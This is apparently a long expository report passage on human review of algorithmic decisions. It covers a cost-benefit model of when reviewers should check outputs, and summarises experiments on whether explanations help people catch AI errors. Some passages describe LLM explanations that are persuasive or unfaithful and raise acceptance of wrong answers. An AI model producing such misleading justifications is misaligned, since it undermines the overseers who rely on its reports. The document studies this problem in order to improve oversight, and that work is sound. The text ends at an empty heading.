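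Making systems more capable will not necessarily end people's aversion to them, because doubts about ability are not the only cause. Sunstein and Gaffe list five reasons for aversion in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*: a desire for agency, a moral or emotional dislike of judgement by algorithms, a belief that certain human experts have unique knowledge, ignorance of why algorithms perform well, and a harsher reaction to an algorithm's errors than to a person's. Accuracy figures might correct the belief about experts and the ignorance about algorithms, but they don't address the desire for agency or the moral or emotional dislike. Superior ability may even put people off. In the experiment reported in *Human–AI collaboration*, people did a decision-making task alongside AI partners. They generally liked a partner less the more its performance differed from their own, and they minded falling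 behind it more than getting ahead.

### When checking is worth it

A simple model helps to separate what a reviewer believes about a system from what is true of it. The model is the author's own illustration and all its figures are invented. A reviewer checks an output when the expected benefit exceeds the cost:

$$\hat{p} \times c \times L > k$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the error rate she believes the system has, $c$ is the chance that a check catches an error, $L$ is the loss from an error that gets through, and $k$ is the effort a check takes. Suppose a check takes 15 minutes and catches half of all errors, and the department counts a missed error as equal to 1,000 minutes of staff time. (A child's safety can't really be measured in staff time, but a department that limits how long staff spend on a file is implicitly trading one against the other.) Checking is then worthwhile if she believes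 the error rate is above 15 / (0.5 × 1,000), or 3%.

If the system's real error rate is 5%, she should check its work, since each check takes 15 minutes and saves 25 on average. If she believes the rate is 2%, she won't check, which is a reasonable choice based on wrong information. The control problem is that as a system improves, a person's estimate of its error rate, $\hat{p}$, falls, and at some point a sensible person stops checking.

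The size of $L$ also depends partly on whether the person overseeing the system bears the consequences of a missed error. It is smaller for a caseworker who never hears about the error than for one who will have to answer for it. This is consistent with a 2000 study, cited by Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, in which people showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or their accuracy, although a later review considered the evidence inconclusive.

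### When the reviewer makes things worse

The rule so far assumes that checking can only help. Reviewers also reject good outputs, and this has to go into the sum. Let $e$ be the system's real error rate, $c$ the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and $w$ the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly overrides. If there are only two possible answers, the share of final decisions that are wrong is

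$$\text{total error} = e(1-c) + (1-e)w$$

If a system errs 5% of the time, and a reviewer corrects half the errors but wrongly overrides 2% of the correct outputs, the total error rate is 4.4% (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.02). That is slightly better than the 5% she would get by approving everything. If she wrongly overrides 5% of the correct outputs, the total rises to 7.25%, and the organisation would do better with no reviewer.

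She breaks even when total error equals $e$, which happens at

$$w = \frac{e\,c}{1-e}$$

At a 5% error rate, the break-even rate is about 2.6%. If the system improves to a 1% error rate and she still catches half the errors, the break-even rate falls to about 0.5%. The table shows why, using 10,000 outputs.

| | System errs 5% of the time | System errs 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions with no reviewer | 500 | 100 |
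| Errors the reviewer misses | 250 | 50 |
| Good outputs spoiled, if she overrides 2% of them | 190 | 198 |
| Wrong decisions in total, at 2% | 440 | 248 |
| Good outputs spoiled, if she overrides 5% of them | 475 | 495 |
| Wrong decisions in total, at 5% | 725 | 545 |
| Break-even rate of wrongful overrides | 2.6% | 0.5% |

The reviewer who overrides 2% of good outputs was useful with the old system, but she more than doubles the number of wrong decisions with the new one, even though she is as skilled and careful as before. This gives some support to the view that aversion will be the larger problem in the long run. Complacency can add at most the errors she would otherwise have caught. As systems improve, there are fewer of those errors and more good outputs to override wrongly.

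A reviewer helps only if more than half of her overrides are right, but this threshold changes with the assumptions. When there are many possible answers, some of her corrections will be wrong. If only 80% of them are right, the break-even rate for the 5% system falls from 2.6% to 2.1%. If the errors she catches are twice as harmful as those she introduces, the rate instead rises from 2.6% to about 5.3%. A reviewer who mainly prevents disasters can therefore be worth having even if she reduces the number of correct decisions.

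*Putting a human in the loop*, a 2024 experiment, demonstrates this trade-off. When participants had to delegate a prediction entirely, 66% chose an algorithm over an equally accurate human. Letting them adjust the recommendation raised the algorithm's share by 7 percentage points and made them more confident in the predictions they submitted, but reduced accuracy. Zerilli, Bhatt and Weller note that being able to change a forecast even slightly may be enough to make people take an algorithm seriously. If so, organisations that want to reduce aversion to algorithms should probably allow small adjustments rather than unlimited ones.

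### Changing the belief without changing the system

An explanation can change how often people believe a system errs without changing how often it does. Suppose fluent reasons beside every score lower the caseworker's estimate of the tool's error rate from 5% to 2%. Under the checking rule she now stops checking, although the tool still errs 5% of the time. Whether this does harm depends on how accurate her overrides were. If she was wrongly overriding 2% of good outputs, stopping adds 60 wrong decisions per 10,000. If she was wrongly overriding 5% of them, stopping prevents 225. An explanation can therefore improve the results while misleading her about the tool's reliability. This doesn't justify misleading her, but it is a good reason not to judge explanations by overall accuracy alone.

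An explanation can also change the other terms of the rule. If the reasons point her to a police record she can look up, a check might take 5 minutes instead of 15. The threshold then falls from 3% to 1%, and she keeps checking even though she now believes the error rate is only 2%. *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams* (Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues, 2023) found signs of effects in both directions. It argues that a run of correct outputs induces loafing, and that explanations reinforce it by making the machine seem competent. Yet in its experiments with 239 people on a criminal justice task, participants who saw explanations alone were better at overriding the machine's errors, while those in whom the experimenters had induced loafing performed poorly.

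A belief that the machine is inferior to a person moves $\hat{p}$ the other way. Suppose she thinks the tool is wrong 20% of the time, when it is actually wrong 5% of the time. She will check every file, which is worth doing at 5%. If the tool's error rate then falls to 1% but her estimate doesn't change, she will keep checking every file, even though each 15-minute check now saves only 5 minutes on average.

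A caseworker's belief about the tool's error rate also affects what she does after checking. Suppose she objects to half of the wrong outputs and 5% of the right ones. If the tool's actual error rate is 5%, then in 10,000 outputs she will raise 250 correct objections and 475 mistaken ones, so only 34% of her objections are right. She should usually let the score stand unless she has found unusually strong evidence, such as an arrest that belongs to a neighbour. But if she believed the error rate was 20%, she would expect 1,000 correct objections and 400 mistaken ones, and would conclude that 71% of her objections were right. She would then feel justified in overriding the tool, and would make the results worse. If she believed the rate was 2%, she would expect only 17% of her objections to be right, and might defer to the tool even after noticing a real mistake.

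A single error can produce this kind of misjudgement. A caseworker who has seen 5 errors in 100 outputs and then sees another should raise her estimate of the error rate from 5% to just under 6%. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* describes a "perfect automation schema", an expectation that algorithms will be flawless. It leads people to treat any error as proof that the whole system is inadequate, so someone who thinks this way might raise their estimate from 1% to 20%. False confidence can be just as detached from experience. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues cite an algorithmic system in Washington, D.C. that was used for 14 years before anyone successfully challenged it in court. The AI Now Institute attributed the delay to a long-held assumption that someone had rigorously validated the system.

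A user's beliefs about a chatbot's ability can affect how well it performs, because the user's own instructions affect the output. *The guarded engagement loop* proposes that people who distrust a language model may use it in a guarded way, get worse answers as a result, and take those answers as confirmation. It also notes that people's reactions to algorithmic errors vary more with the task and the user than early findings implied. The paper's theoretical model cannot show how strongly perceived ability affects reliance overall, which would have to be estimated from pooled experiments.

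An obvious remedy is to tell reviewers the system's real error rate. Zerilli, Bhatt and Weller suggest that continuous feedback, which shows users how the system's performance compares with their own as they work, may keep trust closer to actual accuracy than a cumulative figure does. Such feedback is easy to give when the right answer is known quickly. But the caseworker's tool predicts removals over two years, so the county may have replaced it before anyone can tell her how often it was wrong about this month's families.

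## Interviews and experiments on when people ask for an explanation

A caseworker who can't find out how often her tool is wrong has to decide for each score whether to question it. If Miller is right about everyday explanation, she will question the scores that surprise her. Interviews and experiments mostly support this, although researchers have seldom counted how often people ask for an explanation without being prompted.

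### What users and designers say

In 2019, Jin, Fan and colleagues interviewed 32 people in the Vancouver area who had no technical knowledge of AI (*EUCA*, 2021). They showed participants storyboards of imaginary tools: a house-price estimator, a predictor of diabetes risk, a self-driving car and a bird identifier for a biology student. For each situation, such as a prediction that differed from the user's own estimate, they asked whether participants would accept the AI's help and whether participants would need an explanation.

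Participants first wanted explanations so they could verify the prediction and gain trust in the system. Once they trusted it, their other main reason was self-improvement, such as learning how to lower their diabetes risk.

Verifying a prediction is different from gaining trust in it, because a real check can also end in rejection. One participant, imagining a prediction that contradicted their own belief, described going through the explanations as a "mental validation step" and expected to end up "extremely convinced". Others hoped to find flaws and reject the answer. Some could not have checked the answer at all; one of them said they couldn't judge a medical explanation and would settle for knowing the tool's accuracy.

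Most participants wanted an explanation when a prediction was unexpected. A few who were sure of their own view would have lost trust and ignored the explanation, and others would have asked a human expert. Participants were less interested when the prediction matched their expectations, and one would "not even waste my time" on reasons. Those who still wanted an explanation often had a use for it. One, imagining selling a house, wanted a list of points to show a buyer who complained about the price.

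The participants were answering questions about imaginary tools. The interviewers also supplied both the expected and the unexpected predictions, so we can't tell from the answers how often either would lead someone to ask for an explanation. Most participants were thinking about their own house or health, whereas a caseworker makes decisions about somebody else's family.

In interviews for *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020), 20 design practitioners at IBM described similar behaviour. Users of every product they discussed wanted to know why the system had given a particular output, typically when it surprised them. Sometimes users needed the answer to decide what to do next. For example, a supply-chain manager who learns that a delivery will be late needs to know whether the cause is the weather, which they can't change, or something they could fix with a phone call.

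Liao and colleagues report that product teams also look to explanations to raise adoption, as they often worry that users trust the AI too little. But some designers had seen explanations put users off by exposing reasoning that looked wrong, oversimplified or outdated. A team that judges explanations by adoption would want to remove the ones that expose bad reasoning, even though they are useful to a reviewer.

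Most of the Vancouver participants asked for information about accuracy, but the designers also ranked this near the bottom of users' needs. The designers thought laypeople would struggle with the figures, and feared that users would be put off if accuracy turned out to be worse in practice. Their ranking may not closely reflect what users want, since they all worked for one company and were describing other people's needs.

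People also read the same explanation differently. In *The Who in Explainable AI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021) showed videos of three robots to 96 students on an AI course and 53 online workers with no AI background. Each robot crossed a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded space explorers. The robots made identical moves and differed only in the text beside them. One gave reasons in plain English, another just announced its moves ("I will move right"), and the third displayed unlabelled numbers, which were the algorithm's estimates of how useful each possible move would be.

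Both groups generally ranked the robot that gave reasons highest. But the AI students rated the robot with the numbers as more intelligent than the one that announced its moves, although nobody had told them what the numbers meant. The online workers showed no clear preference on intelligence. Ehsan and colleagues conclude that both groups put unwarranted faith in numbers, the students more so. Technical training may therefore make a reviewer easier to impress with a display that gives her no useful information. However, the two groups differed in more than training, and ranking robots in a video is very different from deciding whether to override one.

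### When a system breaks expectations

In *Does transparency matter when an AI system meets performance expectations?*, Sun, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested the role of surprise with a fictitious dating site and 227 single people in the United States. The site told users that it normally generated five "Top Picks", then showed them two, five or ten. Participants got either no explanation of the matching algorithm, a brief one or a detailed one.

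According to Penn State's *To explain or not?*, the university's account of the experiment, people who received five matches trusted the site without an explanation, while those who received only two needed a detailed one. For people who received ten, Penn State reports that a simple explanation was enough to raise their trust. But according to the paper's abstract, detailed explanations helped when people got either more or fewer matches than promised, and brief ones were more effective when the site delivered what it had promised. In both accounts, people wanted an explanation even when the surprise was pleasant.

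Because the researchers decided which explanation each person saw, the experiment measured which kind raised trust, not how often people would have asked for one. It had nine groups of about 25 people, too few to settle fine points such as how much detail people need when they receive ten matches. The expectation was also about the number of matches, which participants could count. They could not tell whether the people on the list would suit them, so five unsuitable matches would still have met the expectation.

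Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues studied a task closer to a reviewer's in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* In 2022 they asked 218 people online, about 40% of whom had experience as recruiters, to judge six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants read each CV and saw a suitability score, supposedly from an algorithm, before giving their own rating. Three scores matched the applicant's true suitability, which the researchers had set using the judgements of six graduate students. The other three were 40% too low.

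| Average response | Accurate scores | Scores 40% too low |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise at the score (1 to 5) | 2.74 | 3.36 |
| Trust in the algorithm (1 to 5) | 2.97 | 2.53 |
| Gap between the participant's rating and the score (points out of 100) | 14.65 | 26.94 |

The low scores surprised people more, and people who were more surprised trusted the algorithm less and moved further from its score. Statistically, surprise accounted for the whole difference in trust. Participants also moved 12.3 points further from the wrong scores, but surprise accounted for only 5.3 of those points, so their reported surprise does not fully explain how they corrected errors.

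This analysis can't prove that surprise caused the distrust. Participants reported their surprise after rating the applicant, so some may have called a score unexpected because they had just rejected it. Hunsicker and colleagues also made surprise central to their analysis after registering a different plan. They chose a 40% error after pilot testing how large an error people would notice, so the experiment provides good evidence that people react to errors big enough to startle them, but little evidence about smaller ones.

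Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how each qualification had affected the score. The charts for the wrong scores contained visible mistakes, such as a strongly negative bar for a final grade that the CV showed to be above average. The charts did not make wrong scores more surprising, although Hunsicker and colleagues had expected them to. People who saw the charts felt that they understood the algorithm better, and they stayed closer to its wrong scores. Nobody had asked for these charts, and someone who opens a chart because a score looks odd might read it more critically.

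### Explanations with no information in them

If people mainly want reassurance, an empty, or "placebic", explanation might satisfy them. The classic evidence comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). A researcher asked people at a library photocopier to let them go first, giving no reason, a real one ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) reports that when the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed without a reason, 93% with the empty reason and 94% with the real one.

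The photocopier result was limited to small favours, as the empty reason stopped helping when the researcher asked to copy 20 pages. Even with small favours, people may not have been acting mindlessly. The first of the four studies in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), a partial replication with 82 people at copying machines, found that compliance depended on the kind of reason people heard, so they must have paid some attention to its content. Letting a stranger go first is also a courtesy that doesn't require believing anything. A caseworker's decision has far more at stake than 20 pages of copying, though at the end of the week one more click on "accept" may feel like a small favour.

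Eiband and colleagues tested whether the effect also occurs with software. They gave 30 people with IT backgrounds a mock-up of a nutrition app and asked them to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch anyway. Ten participants saw no explanations. Ten saw placebic ones, such as a statement that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten saw more informative ones, which mentioned calories, nutritional values and how certain the system was.

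Two of the 10 people who saw no explanation agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with 9 of the 10 who saw placebic explanations and all 10 who saw informative ones. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, while four people in each of the other groups did.

With ten people in a group, two or three unusual participants could change the results, and Eiband and colleagues sensibly reported no statistical tests. Another problem is that one placebic explanation combined an empty reason with a promise. It told users that they would "reach the best result" with the recommendation because the algorithm had calculated it. Participants in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to the promise. A fairer test would make the same promise to everyone and vary only the reason.

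Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, found a different pattern with what they call bogus explanations, which are detailed and plausible but not faithful at all. Eighty participants each judged whether ten old Eurovision entries had finished first or last, then saw the predictions of a simulated AI that was right half the time. Forty of the participants also saw an explanation with each prediction, which ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics.

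Seven of the 40 people who saw bogus explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with 10 of the 40 who saw none. This is the reverse of what the salad choices suggest, but a gap of three people could easily be due to chance. The group with explanations also happened to do better before seeing any predictions, getting 70% of its first answers right against the other group's 63%, so its members had less reason to switch. Everyone in both groups had also committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, whereas the people planning meals saw the recommendation before choosing.

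Stated trust was again higher with explanations. On a scale from −2 to 2, the median was −0.22 for people who saw bogus explanations and −0.55 for those who didn't, although only 31 people completed this questionnaire. Some explanations praised things the AI supposedly had no information about, such as the singer's delivery, but no participant pointed this out. Participants' choices gave no sign that the bogus explanations persuaded them, but the explanations would have looked persuasive if Spillner and colleagues had collected only trust ratings.

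Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak report in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* that merely believing an explanation is available can give people a false sense of understanding an algorithm, which can lead them to rely on it without good reason. A button labelled "Why this score?" might therefore reassure a caseworker who never clicks it. A county that saw few clicks in its records could wrongly conclude that the button had no effect.

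### Why people question machines more than experts

People seem more inclined to demand reasons from an algorithm than from a human expert. In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) argue that this is partly because people have an illusion of understanding how others decide. As Young describes their first study, online participants read about a human or an algorithm that had to predict reoffending, find disease in an MRI scan or choose a job candidate from a video interview. In all three cases, participants thought they understood the human's process better than the algorithm's.

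Other participants first had to explain how the human or the algorithm would reach the decision, the same exercise that exposed people's overconfidence in their understanding of zips and can openers. Their ratings of their own understanding fell for both, but fell further for the human, and in some cases the difference between the two disappeared. People had apparently overestimated their understanding of the human more than their understanding of the algorithm.

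Bonezzi and colleagues think this happens because people assume that experts decide much as they would. Two further experiments fit this account. In one, telling participants that non-experts could easily judge the risk of reoffending raised their sense of understanding a human expert but not an algorithm. In the other, asking participants to think about how they differed from a radiologist lowered their sense of understanding the radiologist, while the same exercise with an algorithm had no effect. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, found a similar illusion about doctors' decisions and conclude that it contributes to reluctance to use medical AI.

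These ratings measure how well people feel they understand a decision, so they don't show that people would fail to question a doctor whose diagnosis surprised them. People also have a social reason to question machines more than they question each other. Joseph Walther, one of the dating-site researchers, says in Penn State's account that asking another person why they did something can be intrusive and awkward, but people don't seem to mind asking a machine.

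The risk is that a caseworker questions the tool but not the human judgements around it. She might demand reasons for a score of 17 but accept a colleague's note that the parents were "uncooperative", even though the tool may have used that note to calculate the score. She may also question her own judgement too little. When she overrides a score, her reasons feel clear to her, and nobody asks her to explain them.

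### The errors that nobody questions

If reviewers ask about outputs that surprise them, they will rarely ask about an error they would have made themselves. Such errors may be common. Spillner and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people and the AI made mistakes on the same cases. In that experiment, showing people how confident the AI was did not improve their decisions.

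Suppose the caseworker's tool produces 1,000 scores, of which 100 are wrong, and she asks for an explanation only when she disagrees with a score at first sight. She disagrees with 40 of the wrong scores and 90 of the right ones. Of the 130 scores she questions, 31% are wrong, compared with 10% overall, so her disagreement is a useful guide to errors. But the other 60 wrong scores look right to her, and better explanations won't help her catch them because she won't open them.

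The tool can also shape what the caseworker expects. Hunsicker and colleagues found signs of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. Participants rated applicants lower when the algorithm's scores were lower. Similarly, a caseworker who sees the 17 before reading the file may think the file fits a 17. Writing down her own score first would give her an expectation that the tool had not influenced, but this doesn't fully solve the problem. In the student-dropout experiment, people who answered first accepted more of the AI's wrong predictions.

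Her supervisor could instead have her check a random sample of the unsurprising scores against the files. A sample of one in ten of the 870 scores she didn't question would contain 87 files, about 6 of them with errors. Even if she spotted every error, she would have to check about 15 files to find each one, compared with about 3 among the scores that surprised her. A busy office would be tempted to drop the random checks first, although only they would reach the errors that she and the tool both make.

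## Experiments on whether explanations help people catch errors

When a caseworker does open an explanation, it needs to help her tell a wrong score from a right one. In early experiments, people who saw explanations made better decisions than people working alone, but the explanations may have helped only by leading people to copy the AI more often. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in the experiments they tabulated, the AI was more accurate than the people it was helping. In one of them, people classified fake hotel reviews correctly 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with an AI's help, but the AI was right 87% of the time, so anyone who simply copied it would have done better.

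Bansal and colleagues chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online, who judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for US law schools. The AI was RoBERTa, a language model much weaker than today's chatbots. It got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions right. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and how confident it was. Some also saw explanations, which were highlighted passages for the reviews and one- or two-sentence arguments for the logic questions.

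On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw the words behind its answer highlighted. No type of explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing confidence alone in any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. However, 70% of people who saw highlights chosen by a researcher on the beer reviews said the AI's assistance was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its answer and confidence.

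The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw its explanation did about 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this was because most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews and learned to rely on it less. Unlike a caseworker, participants found out after every answer whether they had been right.

The explanations in this experiment also had to improve on information that was already useful, because Bansal and colleagues had adjusted the AI's confidence figures for the reviews to match its real accuracy. Explanations could still help someone who would otherwise see only the AI's answer.

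### When an explanation makes checking cheap

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) replied that people decide whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the effort against the benefit. If following the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will do neither and accept the answer. The researchers predicted that explanations would reduce overreliance when the task was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to check.

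They tested this in five experiments with 731 people online. Participants had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was usually right 80% of the time. In some conditions the AI's path to its chosen exit was highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall.

| Change | Size of maze | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a highlighted path | 10 × 10 | No clear change |
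| Adding a highlighted path | 25 × 25 | No clear change |
| Adding a highlighted path | 50 × 50 | Fell |
| Replacing written directions with a highlighted path | 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 | Fell |
| Turning the path blue after it crosses a wall | 50 × 50 | Fell to zero |
| Raising the bonus for a right answer from 1 cent to 50 cents | 50 × 50 | Fell |

Written directions, such as "left, up, right, up", were no better than no explanation, even though they described the same path. This is good evidence that the effort of checking matters. In the fifth experiment, participants could give up some of their pay, which was at most 100 credits per maze, for an explanation. They valued a highlighted path about 17 credits more in a medium maze than in a small one, and about 19 credits more than written directions.

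Vasconcelos and colleagues expected the highlighted path to help in the medium maze too, but they did not find that it did. The result of zero overreliance came from only 15 people, in an exploratory experiment.

The larger difficulty is that a path through a maze, unlike most explanations, is a proof. Anyone who can follow it to the exit without hitting a wall knows that the exit is right, however the AI found it. Every wrong answer also came with a visible flaw. Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately made the explanations perfect and acknowledge that real ones are not. No list of reasons can prove that a child will be removed from home within two years. The caseworker can confirm that the police made an arrest, but she can't tell from that whether the arrest and two earlier reports justify a score of 17.

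Vasconcelos and colleagues also think their theory explains why Bansal and colleagues found no benefit from explanations. The reviews may have been too easy for an explanation to save any effort, and the arguments about the logic questions may have been too hard to follow. This is plausible, but they suggested it after the results were known. Unless someone measures the effort beforehand, almost any explanation's failure to help can be blamed on the task being too easy or the explanation being too hard to check.

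### When the reviewer has nothing to check against

For *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (2024), Zhang, Buchner and colleagues asked 200 people online in June 2023 to read short biographies and decide whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. A simple statistical model suggested a profession and was right about 74% of the time. About half the participants also saw highlights on the words that counted most for and against the model's suggestion.

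Zhang and colleagues measured how difficult each biography was by how much people disagreed about it when they had no help:

$$d = 1 - \frac{a - 0.2}{0.8}$$

Here $a$ is the share of people who chose the most popular answer, which can't be lower than 0.2 when there are five options. The difficulty is 0.2 if 84% of people chose the same profession, and 0.6 if 52% did.

On the easiest biographies, people who saw highlights accepted fewer wrong suggestions. This advantage shrank as the biographies got harder, and the trend reversed for the hardest ones. The evidence for this pattern is fairly weak. It was statistically significant for how often people accepted wrong suggestions (p = 0.039) but not for how often they chose the right profession (p = 0.118). The benefit on easy biographies was also unexpected, because Zhang and colleagues had predicted that explanations would make no difference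 to easy decisions.

"Hard" means different things in the two experiments. A large maze takes a long time to solve, but it has one right answer that anyone can confirm by following the path. A hard biography isn't longer than an easy one, but it fits two professions about equally well, and highlighting the word "patients" doesn't help anyone choose between physician and surgeon. Both results fit the idea that an explanation helps when it lets people check the answer.

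The caseworker's difficult families are more like the ambiguous biographies than the large mazes. She could probably use the tool's reasons to catch an obviously wrong score, such as a 17 based on a neighbour's arrest. The reasons would help much less with a family that experienced colleagues would disagree about. Zhang and colleagues think such explanations are more useful for easy decisions that people make in large numbers, such as clear cases in content moderation. For harder decisions, they suggest giving people information about the case itself. For example, a medical system could cite relevant research instead of showing how it weighted its inputs.

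### Explanations from language models

Explanations that highlight words can look odd when a system is wrong, but a language model can write a fluent argument for almost any answer. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) varied how persuasive such arguments were and found no meaningful gain in accuracy. People followed the AI more, and their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as on right ones. The persuasive explanations also made people slower, so rushing alone doesn't explain the extra acceptance.

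Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared the kinds of explanation that chatbots now offer. They recruited high school graduates, who knew enough science to follow an explanation but seldom enough to solve the problems themselves. The problems came from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Each participant judged whether each of eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, was right. The researchers chose the problems so that four answers were right and four wrong. Participants earned an extra 25 cents for every correct judgement.

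Palod and colleagues compared five groups of 25 people. The first saw only R1's answers. The second also saw its full reasoning trace, the text it had generated before answering, and the third saw a summary of that trace. The fourth saw an argument for the answer, which another model had written afterwards, and the fifth saw arguments for and against it. The shares of right and wrong answers that people accepted can be calculated from the reported accuracy figures.

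| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 8 | 54% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 21 | 60% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 12 | 56% |
| Reasons for the answer | 75% | 58% | 17 | 58% |
| Reasons for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 | 60% |

Palod and colleagues found that people who saw reasoning traces accepted 15 points more of the right answers but only 2 points more of the wrong ones. Even that small increase may not be real, because a separate set of figures in the paper puts acceptance of wrong answers at 54.0% with a trace and 54.2% without. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that traces are "persuasive but not informative". If traces only persuaded people, acceptance of right and wrong answers should have risen by about the same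 amount. The paper draws the same conclusion about one-sided reasons, and says that only two-sided reasons improve people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. One-sided reasons fit the description better than traces do, but they still raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong ones by only about 5.

The paper's main measure, "false trust", is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was lower with every kind of explanation (40.9% to 43.9%) than with none (47.3%), although Palod and colleagues write that traces and one-sided reasons increased it.

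None of this proves that traces are useful either. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so two groups could easily differ by 14 points by chance. The real margin is probably wider, because each person supplied four of those judgements. All the differences in how often people accepted wrong answers, including the apparent benefit of two-sided reasons, are smaller than 14 points.

If the figures are roughly right, the better explanation depends on how often the AI is wrong. Traces and two-sided reasons tie when half the answers are wrong, as they were here. Suppose instead that only 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and people accept right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. People who see two-sided reasons would accept 47 wrong answers and reject 291 right ones, while people who see traces would accept 55 wrong answers and reject 216 right ones. Traces would therefore lead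 to fewer mistakes overall. Both groups would still make far more mistakes than someone who accepted every answer, though people would probably reject fewer answers if they learned that the AI was usually right.

### Whether a helpful explanation means a right answer

Palod and colleagues also asked participants whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83% of the one-sided reasons but only 56.5% of the full traces. A different model wrote the one-sided reasons after R1 had answered, so they could not have been a record of how R1 reached its answer. Palod and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Sharma and colleagues that people rated responses with unfaithful explanations as just as trustworthy as responses with genuine explanations when they saw the two kinds separately.

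These answers let us run the Bayesian test on real readers. When participants called a trace helpful, they accepted the AI's answer 87% of the time. The published percentages imply that the answer was right only about 55% of the time when they called the trace helpful, barely above the 50% they could have expected without reading anything. When they called the trace unhelpful, the answer was right about 44% of the time. Participants therefore treated finding a trace helpful as strong evidence that the answer was right, when it was only weak evidence.

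Participants judged 67% of answers correctly when they found the trace unhelpful, compared with 56% when they found it helpful. An explanation that reads badly may therefore help a reviewer. The summaries of traces that companies usually show could lose this benefit, because a summary can remove the confusion and backtracking that would have made a reader suspicious. In this experiment, participants did less well with the summary than with the full trace, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

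The results also varied with whether participants knew the answer. Those who said they did were right 80% of the time with no explanation and 61.5% of the time with two-sided reasons. Those who couldn't solve the problem were right 47% of the time with no explanation and 57% with two-sided reasons. The groups who knew the answer were small, so these figures are only suggestive, but a made-up argument against a right answer could plausibly confuse someone who would otherwise have recognised that it was right.

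### Screening real proposals

Most of these tasks have little in common with the work people do for an organisation. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals submitted to a 2024 health equity challenge run by MIT Solve. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making*, 72 of the evaluators were experts and 156 were community volunteers without that expertise. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each proposal, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons.

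Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators with the AI were 19% more likely than those working alone to agree with its recommendation, especially when it recommended rejection. Both groups with the AI also made better decisions. Written reasons made evaluators follow the AI more but did not improve their decisions further. The most persuasive reasons read well and were consistent across criteria. Lane and colleagues think evaluators used this coherence as a shortcut for judging whether the recommendation was right.

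Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes a newer version of the analysis that is less favorable to explanations. Recommendations alone improved decisions, but recommendations with reasons did not. Evaluators who read the reasons were less likely to override a mistaken rejection, so they rejected more proposals that a panel of experts would have advanced. The two versions differ on whether recommendations with reasons were better than no AI, but in both, adding reasons did not improve decisions.

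These results call for caution, partly because a "better" decision here means one that matches the experts' view, and experts can also turn down a good idea. The agreement figures are also puzzling. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's account of the newer version, reports about 75% agreement with the AI both with and without reasons, against 54% for people who never saw its recommendations. If that is correct, the reasons can't have raised overall agreement by much. They may mainly have changed which recommendations people followed, leading them to accept more of the AI's mistaken rejections.

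The same behaviour can also look like a success. The Harvard summary of the 2024 version calls recommendations with explanations particularly effective and notes that evaluators were more willing to follow them.

Professional training may not remove the problem. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a *Nature Medicine* experiment with primary care doctors and laypeople in which explanations could do more harm than good in some situations.

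### The same kind of explanation on two tasks

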